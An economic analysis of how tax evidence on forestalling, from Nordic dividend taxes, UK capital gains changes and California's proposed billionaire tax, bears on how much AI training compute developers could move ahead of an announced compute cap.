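Parents move births around holidays even when no money is at stake. Using Californian records, *Holiday, Just One Day Out of Life* finds 18% fewer births on and just after a holiday. The missing births occur between 11 days before the holiday and 16 days after it. A larger payment might persuade more parents to move a birth, but could hardly widen that window much.

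Australian parents had seven weeks' notice, so they could respond only by changing the date of delivery. Given a year's notice, some couples could also have waited to conceive, which could have moved births by months.

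## How notice, doubt and cut-off dates change the response

Lawmakers choose how much warning people get of a new rule, though they cannot shorten the time some responses take, such as a pregnancy or the building of a pipeline. They also affect how likely people think the rule is beforehand, and they can set a cut-off date that falls before the law passes.

### Two years' notice and one day's

In 2004 Norway announced that individuals, who then paid no tax on their dividends, would pay a top rate of 28% from 2006. The Norwegian Government's *The 2006 Tax Reform* traces the plan to a committee that reported in 2003 and describes a broad political consensus behind it, so company owners had long notice of a change that was likely to go ahead. Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle (2013) point out in *Are Closely-Held Firms Tax Shelters?* that owners had a reason to take as much as they could out of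 their companies in 2004 and 2005, and to leave profits in afterwards.

Alstadsæter and Fjærli (2009) found in *Neutral taxation of shareholder income?* that dividends from unlisted companies surged before 2006 and dropped sharply afterwards. Mature companies were more likely to pay dividends, while companies with fast-growing assets more often kept all their profits. The payouts seem to have drained the companies' own funds, and their debts rose relative to the owners' stake.

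Finland raised its dividend tax in 2005. According to *Anticipating Tax Changes* (Kari, Karikallio and Pirttilä, 2008), the combined tax on profit that a company pays out rose from 29% to 40.5%. The reform affected some types of company differently from others, so Kari and his colleagues could compare companies that expected a tax rise with the rest, using records of all Finnish firms from 1999 to 2004. Those that expected a rise increased their dividends by 10% to 50% before the reform. For a company that pays once a year, that is an extra 1.2 to 6 months of normal dividends.

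These companies did not cut investment to pay the extra dividends. Kari and Karikallio later found that closely held companies facing the higher tax paid somewhat smaller dividends after the reform, perhaps because of timing, and that their investment still did not fall.

They take this as support for the "new view" of dividend taxation. On this view, a company that invests its past profits must eventually pay the money to shareholders. A constant tax rate takes the same share whenever the company pays, so only an expected change in the rate gives it a reason to change its investment or dividends. On the old view, companies depend on new money from shareholders, so a dividend tax permanently discourages investment. If the new view is right, nearly all of the response in Finland was a change in timing.

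We can't tell from the two reforms how much extra notice adds to the response, because the tax increases also differed in size. Norway's reduced what owners kept after tax by 28%, and Finland's by 16%. Longer notice probably made it easier for companies to find the cash. Norwegian companies took on more debt, and Finnish ones continued to invest. American companies that paid special dividends in late 2012 had only weeks to prepare, and many cut research and capital spending.

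On 22 June 2010 the UK government announced that the capital gains tax rate for higher earners would rise from 18% to 28% the next day. A higher earner who sold after the rise kept £72 of every £100 of gain instead of £82, a slightly larger loss than American investors faced at the end of 1986.

But investors had some warning of the rise. The new coalition government had said in May that it wanted to tax gains on non-business assets at rates close to those on income, so investors had several weeks to sell and had reason to fear a rate of 40% or more. Annual totals are a poor guide to how many sold in that time, because the tax year had begun on 6 April and its total combines sales before and after the change. In October 2024, when the UK again raised the rate on the day of the announcement, rumours had already set off a rush to sell. Withholding official notice therefore mainly prevents early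 sales by people who want to be sure of the change before they sell, or who need months to find a buyer.

### A rise that may not happen

Suppose two people each have a gain of $100,000, one on shares and the other on a rental house. The legislature may raise the tax rate from 20% to 30%, which would cost each of them an extra $10,000 if they had not sold before the increase. Selling early costs the share owner $1,000 in fees and lost returns. It costs the house owner $6,000, mostly because a seller in a hurry has to accept a lower price.

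| | Shares | Rental house |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of selling early | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Net gain from selling early if the rise is certain | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Average net gain if the chance is 50% | $4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Chance of passage above which selling early pays | 10% | 60% |

At even odds, the share owner should still sell and the house owner should not. Selling makes sense for the share owner once the chance is a little above 10%, and a newspaper rumour could raise it that far before anybody has drafted a bill.

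However, both owners do better to wait for the vote if they will still have time afterwards to sell at the old rate. The share owner who waits gains $9,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $4,500. The house owner's average rises from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $2,000. So it makes most sense to act on a rumour when the new rate may apply at once, as in Britain in 2010 and 2024, or when the sale would take longer than the time between the vote and the effective date.

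Waiting also protects people if the government drops the tax change. Sweden's government scheduled a higher dividend tax on closely held companies for 1 January 2018 but withdrew it on 26 August 2017, as *Firm level responses to a discontinued dividend tax reform* (2025) recounts. Any owner who had already paid a dividend to avoid the rise had paid tax early for no benefit, which an owner who planned to wait until December avoided.

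A tax rise on American dividends looked doubtful at the end of 2010 and almost certain by late 2012. Buchanan, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *Uncertainty and firm dividend policy* that companies tended to start or raise dividends in the year before each expected increase. But in 2012 they were less likely to start regular dividends and more likely to start special ones.

The difference makes sense because investors treat a regular dividend as a commitment, and a company's share price usually falls when it cuts one. Starting a regular dividend in 2010 was reasonable if the low tax rate was likely to continue. When the rate was about to rise, a special dividend let shareholders receive money at the low rate without committing the company to further dividends taxed at the higher rate.

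Buchanan and colleagues also found that companies responded most when more of their shareholders were liable for the tax, and they conclude that uncertain companies prepare for the worst. But companies had reason to act early in 2010 even without assuming the worst, because the top rate was due to rise by 24.6 percentage points. A 50% chance of that increase meant an expected rise of 12.3 points, more than the actual rise in 2013.

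The January dividends described earlier fit the calculation less well. Even a modest chance of a tax rise should have justified paying them a few days early, yet far fewer companies did so in 2010 than in 2012. Boards may largely ignore a tax rise until it looks likely. If so, doubt reduces early action by more than the lower probability alone would justify.

### Rules that catch early action

A government can also make some early action pointless with an anti-forestalling rule. The rule applies the new tax to transactions that people have brought forward only on paper, such as paying now for something they will receive after the change. It doesn't affect people who actually buy or sell before the change.

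Britain set a cut-off date when it put VAT on private school fees. VAT is often due when the customer pays, so parents could otherwise have avoided it by paying for several years of schooling in advance. On 29 July 2024 the government announced 20% VAT on fees for terms starting from 1 January 2025, including any fees paid in advance from the day of the announcement. A parent facing fees of £15,000 a year could no longer save £3,000 by paying in August for the following year.

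The effect of this rule is hard to measure because a payment that a parent decides not to make leaves no record. The rule also came too late to stop everyone. Labour had promised the tax before it won the election on 4 July, so parents with enough savings could have paid before the cut-off. A compute cap could include a similar rule by exempting only models finished by the day of the announcement, rather than all those finished by the effective date.

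Backdating goes further, because it attaches a tax to what people did, or where they lived, before the law existed.

### California's billionaire tax

In October 2025 a healthcare workers' union proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. It expected the tax to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. Californians would vote on the proposal in November 2026, but the tax would apply only to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January that year.

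| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | The union files its first text, 10 weeks before the residence date |
| 26 November 2025 | The union files an amended text, five weeks before the residence date |
| 1 January 2026 | Residence date, which decides who owes the tax |
| 3 November 2026 | Vote |
| 31 December 2026 | Valuation date, which decides how much they owe |

The first text, in the California Attorney General's *2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (2025), would have charged three quarters of the tax to people who left California during 2025. Noonan, Chase and Kelly (2026) note in *California's New Wealth Tax Proposal* that the amendment removed this provision. For someone worth $10 billion, this change, made five weeks before the end of the year, increased the saving from leaving by then from $125 million to $500 million.

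*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) says the early residence date was meant to stop people leaving. Saez had advised the proposal's backers without pay. To estimate the effect of longer notice, the paper uses a study of state estate taxes, which are charged on what people leave when they die. These taxes average 8.25% for billionaires and reduce the number of the 400 richest Americans who die in a state by 35%. Scaling that down to a 5% tax suggests a loss of 21% of the tax base. This figure is rough, partly because retired people can move more easily than people who still run companies.

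In March, Fortune (2026) wrote that six of the state's 214 billionaires had reportedly left in time, and that their share of the tax would have been about $27 billion. Its list in May consisted of Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel, the lender Don Hankey, the former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick and the film director Steven Spielberg. City Journal lists the investor David Sacks in place of Kalanick.

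Researchers at Stanford University's Hoover Institution calculated that the six departures removed $536 billion, or nearly 30% of the wealth the tax would have covered. They suspected that others had left without announcing it, and expected the tax to raise only about $40 billion. The proposal's supporters had allowed for 10% avoidance, according to the researchers' summary, *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*.

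Boll and colleagues doubt that these moves would have ended California tax residency. To end it, a person has to move most of their personal and business ties out of the state, and buying a house in Florida is not enough. They think only someone who had started well before the proposal could have finished by 1 January, and they cite tax lawyers who were sceptical that any billionaire had managed it.

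Page and Brin account for most of the disagreement, because they own almost a quarter of the wealth of California's billionaires, by Boll and colleagues' estimate. If they had still been residents on 1 January, the known departures would have removed only a few per cent of the tax base. Short notice also looks more effective by headcount, since fewer than 3% of the billionaires are known to have left, far below the 21% that Boll and colleagues would expect with long notice. But the tax depended on wealth, so two successful moves could have cost more revenue than dozens of others.

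The Hoover researchers also estimated that California would end up $25 billion worse off, because people who leave stop paying its income tax. Since the wealth tax would raise $40 billion, this implies about $65 billion in lost income tax. Boll and colleagues estimate that all of California's billionaires together pay $3.2 billion a year, so the loss equals about 20 years of their current payments. The Hoover figure therefore depends on billionaires paying much more than this, or on their payments growing rapidly.

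Billionaires could also still respond to the valuation date, which was almost a year away. A funding round puts a price on a start-up's shares, so its owners had a reason to delay new funding until 2027. But the AI developer Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February.

### Objections to backdating, and the replies

The US Constitution allows some backdating of tax changes. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a retroactive change to an estate tax deduction, noting that Congress had acted promptly to correct a mistake and gone back only a modest period. Courts have also consistently accepted tax changes backdated to the start of the year in which they were passed.

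Walczak argues in *Mid-Year Movers and the California Wealth Tax* that a wholly new tax is different. In 1927 and 1928 the Supreme Court refused to apply a new gift tax to gifts made before it became law. In the 1928 case the giver had acted only days before the bill passed its final chamber, and very probably knew the tax was coming. The court still held that a taxpayer "ought not to be required to guess the outcome of pending measures".

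Supporters of the California tax relied on a 1916 ruling that upheld the federal income tax, which Congress had passed in October 1913 and applied from March of that year. Walczak replies that in February 1913 the states had ratified a constitutional amendment allowing an income tax, so the court did not have to approve a start date from before the tax was permitted. The court's later gift tax rulings favour Walczak, although in 1994 the majority questioned whether those rulings still carried authority.

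The proposal would also have taxed people who moved away during 2026 on their whole fortune, including anything they gained after leaving. Walczak argues that this penalizes moving between states, which the Constitution protects. The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* shows that people could have asked for a smaller tax bill. They would have had to prove that they had not substantially built up their wealth in California, and had not substantially maintained it there for a total of one year in the previous four.

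If a court rejected the residence date, the text would have required the court to substitute the earliest lawful date. This protected the tax but weakened the backdating. Someone worth $10 billion who thought there was a 20% chance that a court would choose a date after their departure could expect to save $100 million on average by leaving in the spring of 2026.

Noonan and colleagues think it unfair that the union seemed to have deliberately given as little notice as it reasonably could. Supporters answered that the proposal had been public, and in the news, before the residence date, but they also argued that hardly anyone could have moved in time. Walczak points out that notice barely counts as notice if people cannot act on it. A better defence is that people need to know what they will owe, but a government has no duty to help them avoid it. That defence is weaker for a tax that voters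 had not yet approved, since nobody could know in January whether they would owe anything.

Backdating is also hard to repeat. Boll and colleagues accept that a state could not keep surprising people with one-time taxes. If a government backdates one tax, people have more reason to act on the next rumour.

The courts never had to decide, because voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, which only another public vote can undo (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). The union plans to try again in 2028.

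Voters rejected the tax, so the billionaires who left would not have owed it if they had stayed. Boll and colleagues expect the effect of such moves to fade if people stop expecting a wealth tax, either because those who left come back or because new fortunes replace theirs. Fortune had named Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, among those who said they had moved after the residence date, but ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that he later said he would stay in California for eight years.

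The backdated residence date left people little time to move, but opponents of the tax still had ten months before the vote, which they used to campaign. Their $378 million campaign cost about 0.4% of what the tax was supposed to raise.

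## How much training compute could be moved before a cap

An AI developer that learns of a coming compute cap has a certain number of chips and a certain number of days left. Multiplying them out gives an upper limit on what it can train before the deadline:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × share of the fleet used × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share is the fraction of the developer's chips that work on the run. The rest serve customers, run experiments or sit idle.

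Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s working on one run perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. The run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about seven hours, 10²⁶ after about 29 days and 10²⁷ after about 290 days. With three times as many chips, it would reach 10²⁷ in about 96 days.

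A utilization of 40% is somewhat high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. They assume lower figures for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. At 25%, every run in the example would take 1.6 times as long.

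### The cap and the notice window

Solving the formula for the number of chips shows how many a developer needs to finish a run of a given size within the notice window. The table uses the same speed and 40% utilization, and assumes the chips start running on the day of the announcement.

| Size of run, FLOP | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4,100 | 960 | 320 | 80 |
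| 10²⁵ | 41,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10²⁶ | 410,000 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ | 4.1 million | 960,000 | 320,000 | 79,000 |

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes. With three months' notice, a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with 320 chips. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range that Denain and Wu use, that run would cost $1 million to $2 million, which a great many companies and universities could afford. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish about 300 runs of that size in the same three months.

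If the cap were 10²⁷, finishing a run of that size before it took effect would be much harder. Doing so in the same three months would require 320,000 chips on a single run and cost $1 billion to $2 billion, so only a handful of developers could try. With only a week's notice, nearly all of them would be unable to finish, whereas a week is still plenty of time for a run of 10²⁴.

However, counting the runs that exceed a low cap exaggerates what a rush would achieve. According to Scher and colleagues, the downloadable models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their proposal would exempt both, so another model of that size would add little. A developer gains most from a model well beyond existing ones. The largest run it can fit into the window depends only on its chips and the time it has, not on the level of the cap.

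A developer also doesn't have to judge the length of a run exactly. It saves copies of the model during training, so if time runs short it can stop and keep a weaker model, whereas a half-built pipeline is useless. But a model usually needs further training after the main phase before it is useful to customers, and the developer has to leave time for that too.

### What can change before the deadline

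The government sets the number of seconds. A developer can raise the other factors, some much faster than others. The times below are rough estimates, and some rest on little evidence.

| Factor | How to raise it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet | Take chips from experiments or customers | Days to weeks |
| Utilization | Improve software and lose less time to faults | Weeks to months, for a modest gain |
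| Speed per chip | Use less precise arithmetic | Weeks to months of testing |
| Chips | Rent them from another company | Weeks to months, if any are available |
| Chips | Order new ones, with power and buildings | A year or more |

The share of compute used for training can change fastest because the developer already has the chips and only has to reassign them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could make companies slow down with little setup time, for example by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers. If developers can move chips out of training that quickly, they can probably move them in quickly too, although a large run is harder to start than to stop.

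Renting chips need not slow a developer that wants to move training ahead of a cap. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips under long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A developer with such a contract needs a cloud provider's spare capacity only if it wants more chips than it already has.

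Training with less precise arithmetic offers a one-off gain in speed. In Denain and Wu's figures, an H800's top speed is about 50% higher with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. But only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit training, and a developer with a deadline may not want to try an unfamiliar method on its largest run.

Buying more chips is the slowest way to add compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware after delivery in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names advanced packaging and high-speed memory as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. A single customer might pay to get chips sooner, but then another customer's chips would arrive later.

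Developers therefore commit to capacity far ahead. Anthropic has promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing, according to its filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Some of the contracts start between 2028 and 2031. A cap announced six months ahead would take effect before any of that later capacity became available.

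Renting from a rival is quicker. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, from Elon Musk's AI company. In the worked example, that many H100s take 96 days to reach 10²⁷. The deal shows that a developer can rent a very large cluster from a rival, but it did not increase the world's stock of chips. If several developers tried to rent extra chips before the same deadline, they would mostly bid up the price, as the farmers did for barns.

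Some spare capacity exists outside the largest developers. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of those. But the market was already tight in May 2026, when chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

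### What the largest developers could finish

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates those five developers' fleets in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its top speed. The last two columns give the formula's results for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilization.

| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 | 90% range | Days with 10% of the fleet | Days with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
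| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 166 | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 183 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 243 | 49 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 291 | 58 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 470 | 94 |

With three months' notice at the end of 2025, none of the five companies could have reached 10²⁷ using a tenth of its chips. Using half their chips, four could have reached it, and SpaceXAI would have missed by a few days. If that half had run at 25% utilization, only three would have reached it, and Meta would have narrowly missed.

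OpenAI's chip fleet quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets to grow about as much that year. A fleet four times as large as OpenAI's in December 2025 could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about six weeks using a tenth of its chips. A notice period that would have been too short for a run of this size at the end of 2025 may therefore be long enough a year later, even if the developer doesn't rush.

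The totals overstate what one run can use, because a run works best on many chips of the same kind with fast connections between them. Anthropic's fleet includes chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, spread across several cloud providers. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that assigns work to chips. That software could help free one large site for training by sending customers' requests elsewhere. The largest single site Anthropic used at the end of 2025 was probably Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole campus had worked on one run, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken about 58 days.

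Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the same computation in 4 to 19 days if the work divided perfectly among that many chips. It would have taken longer in practice, because each added chip speeds up a run less once the chips spend much of their time exchanging results. Even so, OpenAI would no longer have needed three months' notice to finish a run of that size before a cap.

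### The ceiling on a rush

The same reasoning limits the number of months of training that a developer can move. Suppose it normally uses a share s of its fleet for training, and raises this to k times s for a notice window of W months. In each of those months it does (k − 1)s more training than usual. Dividing the total by a normal month's training, s, gives

months moved = (k − 1) × W

A developer that normally trains on 10% of its chips and raises this to 30% for three months does nine months' worth of its usual training. Three months' worth would have happened anyway, so it has moved six months' worth to before the cap.

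A developer cannot use more than its whole fleet for training, so k can be at most 1/s, where s is the normal share. If that share is 10%, k is at most ten, and three months' notice allows at most 27 months of training to move. If the developer needs d months to free the chips and prepare the run, it can move at most (k − 1) × (W − d) months of training. In the example of a tripled share, one month of preparation reduces the amount moved from six months to four.

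Growth in a developer's fleet makes it easy to overstate how much training was moved ahead of a cap. A fleet that quadruples in a year doubles in six months. If the developer keeps using the same share of it for training, then over those six months it does about 8.7 months' worth of training at the starting pace. An analyst who used the month before the announcement as the baseline would wrongly conclude that 2.7 months' worth had been moved forward. The baseline has to grow with the fleet, just as the baseline for capital gains in 1986 had to allow for rising share prices.

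### How developers divide their chips

k can be larger when a smaller share of the fleet normally goes to training. Denain and Wu estimated this share for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. They compared the cost of final training runs, which produce the released models, with all spending on computing for research and development (R&D). The last two columns apply the ceiling to a three-month window.

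| Developer | Final runs as a share of R&D compute spending | Months moved if all R&D compute went to final runs | Months moved if half of the rest did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 28 | 14 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | 21 | 11 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | 10 | 5 |

These ceilings exclude the chips that serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. If it had also used the customer-serving chips for training, its ceiling would have been about 40 months.

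MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, for which Denain and Wu could only give a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out that model's family lowers the final runs' share to about 12%, similar to Z.ai's.

Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than operations, and that experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs. Spending is the better measure for the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on how many chips a developer can move, and a chip moved from an experiment to a final run operates at the final run's utilization.

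A more serious doubt is what to count as training. Much of the rest of R&D computing goes to experiments, some of which are themselves sizeable training runs, and to models that the company never releases. A cap on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to those as well. If "normal training" means all R&D computing, it used about half of OpenAI's fleet in 2025. In that case k could be at most two, and three months' notice could move at most three months of training. The 28-month and three-month ceilings involve much the same chips, because a developer reaches the 28-month ceiling by turning its experiments into final runs and does hardly any more computing in total.

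More recent figures are scarcer. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D, or 60% of the total, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, so a company can change how it divides its compute.

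*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a much more detailed breakdown, in which an AI company puts 64% of its compute into improving its models, 19% into serving customers and 4% into checking for misuse, while 7% stands idle. The figures are a hypothetical example of the disclosures that Larsen and Dean's organization, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to make. Because they are hypothetical and don't separate final runs from experiments, they can't be used to estimate k. The idle compute would not help much in a rush, since it consists of spare chips, broken equipment and new equipment that is not yet running.

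### What training early costs

Stopping experiments is the easiest way to free chips at first, because it doesn't affect customers. But experiments show a developer which ideas work before it commits to a large run, and some of these chips also generate data for the run. A developer that stopped all this work on the day of the announcement would have to train with whatever design it had ready. If it kept the experiments going for the first month of a three-month window, it would have two months left for the run, and a ceiling of 28 months would fall to 19. After the cap, it could still run the experiments it had postponed, but only those small enough to fall within the cap.

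OpenAI's record suggests that factors other than chip supply can limit the size of a training run. Its R&D spending on computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found better results from the later phase of training, but learning how to do much more of it would have taken time, and the company did not want to fall behind competitors. Developers would face similar time pressure before a cap, and those that had not yet learned how to use more compute well would gain little from spare chips.

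Moving chips from serving customers to training reduces revenue immediately. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Only part of that compute served customers. If half of it did, as at OpenAI in 2025, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about four dollars of revenue. Moving a tenth of the chips serving customers to training for three months would then free $280 million worth of compute and lose almost $1.2 billion in revenue. Anthropic could reduce the loss by turning away its least profitable work first, but it could also lose much more if customers went to a competitor and stayed there.

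On those figures, Anthropic would do better to rent extra chips, even at twice the usual price, but it is doubtful that anyone would have them to rent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. Anthropic's suppliers also need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that the suppliers may put those products first.

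A developer that trains early also has fewer chips than it would have had later. If its fleet doubles every six months, a run moved up from December to June has to be half the size or take twice as long. The developer may still prefer a smaller model to none, since the cap would make the December run illegal. But it would then be replacing the planned run with a smaller one, and counting only the months moved would miss that difference.

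The early model also uses older methods. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be more capable when an agreement starts than they are now. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a rushed model of 10²⁶ after a little over four years. The agreement they propose would also restrict research into such methods, which would slow the improvement of legal models but let a developer that had rushed keep its lead for longer.

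## How far the tax evidence applies to AI developers

Taxpayers seldom change the timing of every payment they could. Almost three quarters of the Danish managers with a December bonus took it at the usual time, and most American companies paid no special dividend in 2012. Similarly, a developer might bring forward less training before a compute cap than its chips would allow.

The tax evidence supports predicting a rush to train models before a compute cap only if we assume that developers expect the cap, value a model finished in time more than any they could train afterwards, can train early, and would gain more from hurrying than they would lose. Each of these assumptions held in some tax episodes and failed in others.

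### Doubt about the cap

American boards were far less willing to bring forward a January dividend in 2010, when Congress might still have extended the low tax rate, than in 2012, when a rise looked almost certain. In late 2026, AI developers had more reason to doubt that a cap was coming than those boards had to doubt a tax rise in 2010, because the Trump administration opposed any slowdown. In September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown a few days later, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that the US and China might never agree on a limit they could verify. A cap may have become more likely since then. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports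 that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes growing calls for restrictions.

Developers also couldn't tell which activity a limit would cover, because proposals differ. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and Dean proposed capping the share of its compute that a company may spend on improving its models. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. Lifland and colleagues would begin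 with a temporary ban on all frontier training.

The last column of the table is an inference from the design of each limit.

| Proposal | What it would limit | What a developer might do early |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Compute used in one training run | Finish a large run |
| Pachocki | How well a model predicts text | Finish a model that predicts better than the limit allows |
| Amodei | Use of a new model for AI research | Put a new model to work on research |
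| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute spent on improving models | Run experiments and training of every size |
| Lifland and colleagues | All frontier training, for a time | Finish any run already under way |

Investors at the end of 1985 were in a similar position, since they knew that reform was likely but not which rates Congress would choose. People who guess wrong can act early and gain nothing. Britons who hurried to sell second homes before the October 2024 Budget saved no tax, because the government didn't change the rate on those sales. Similarly, a developer that rushed a huge training run before a limit that turned out to apply to its research compute would have used months of chip time without gaining any exemption.

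### What an exempt model would be worth

A developer's incentive to finish training early depends on which models the cap exempts. If it exempts only models finished by the day of the announcement, a developer gains nothing by rushing afterwards. If it exempts all models finished by the effective date, the reward for rushing could be much larger than any tax saving. The developer can sell access to an exempt model for years, and rivals could not lawfully overtake it just by training with more compute.

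That advantage would end sooner if only American developers faced the cap. Lifland and colleagues estimate the US lead over China at four to eight months, but they think China would take about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A rushed model would stay ahead for perhaps a year, after which American customers might switch to a Chinese one.

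The value of training a model before the cap also depends on what the developer is allowed to do to it afterwards. In pretraining, the main phase of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. A developer that finished only pretraining before the cap would therefore miss much of the benefit if the rules also restricted further training, as Scher and colleagues propose.

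### Whether developers could move training

A developer with long-term control of its chips needs nobody's permission to act early, just like an executive with stock options. Developers redirected people and computing quickly in 2026, though they did so to slow down. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to projects that included alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

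But the chips were already in use. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it did not have enough compute, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position can find chips for an early training run only by dropping experiments or turning away more customers. It is more like the companies that cut research to pay special dividends in 2012 than like an investor selling shares.

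### An elasticity for a ban

An economist could object that a tax elasticity has no meaning for a ban. Elasticities are estimated from tax changes that reduce what people keep by perhaps a tenth or a third, whereas a ban is equivalent to a 100% tax. The equations for executive pay use the logarithm of the share left after tax. At a 100% tax rate, that share is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the equations predict an infinite rush to act beforehand.

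Scaling up the response in proportion to the tax change also gives an impossible answer. Investors in 1986 moved about 6.5 months of normal gains when their net-of-tax share was about to fall by a tenth. Ten times that response, for a complete loss, would be about 65 months. A developer that normally uses a tenth of its chips for final training runs could move at most 54 months of normal training into a six-month window, even if it stopped using its chips for anything else on the first day.

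The objection is right about elasticities, and nobody should apply one to a cap. But a ban still costs a developer a finite amount, namely the extra profit it could have made from the banned model compared with the best legal one. It can weigh that amount as a taxpayer weighs a tax saving. Rushing pays if

p × q × V > C

where p is the chance that the cap takes effect on time, q is the chance that the exemption survives, V is the extra profit from an exempt model, and C is the cost of rushing.

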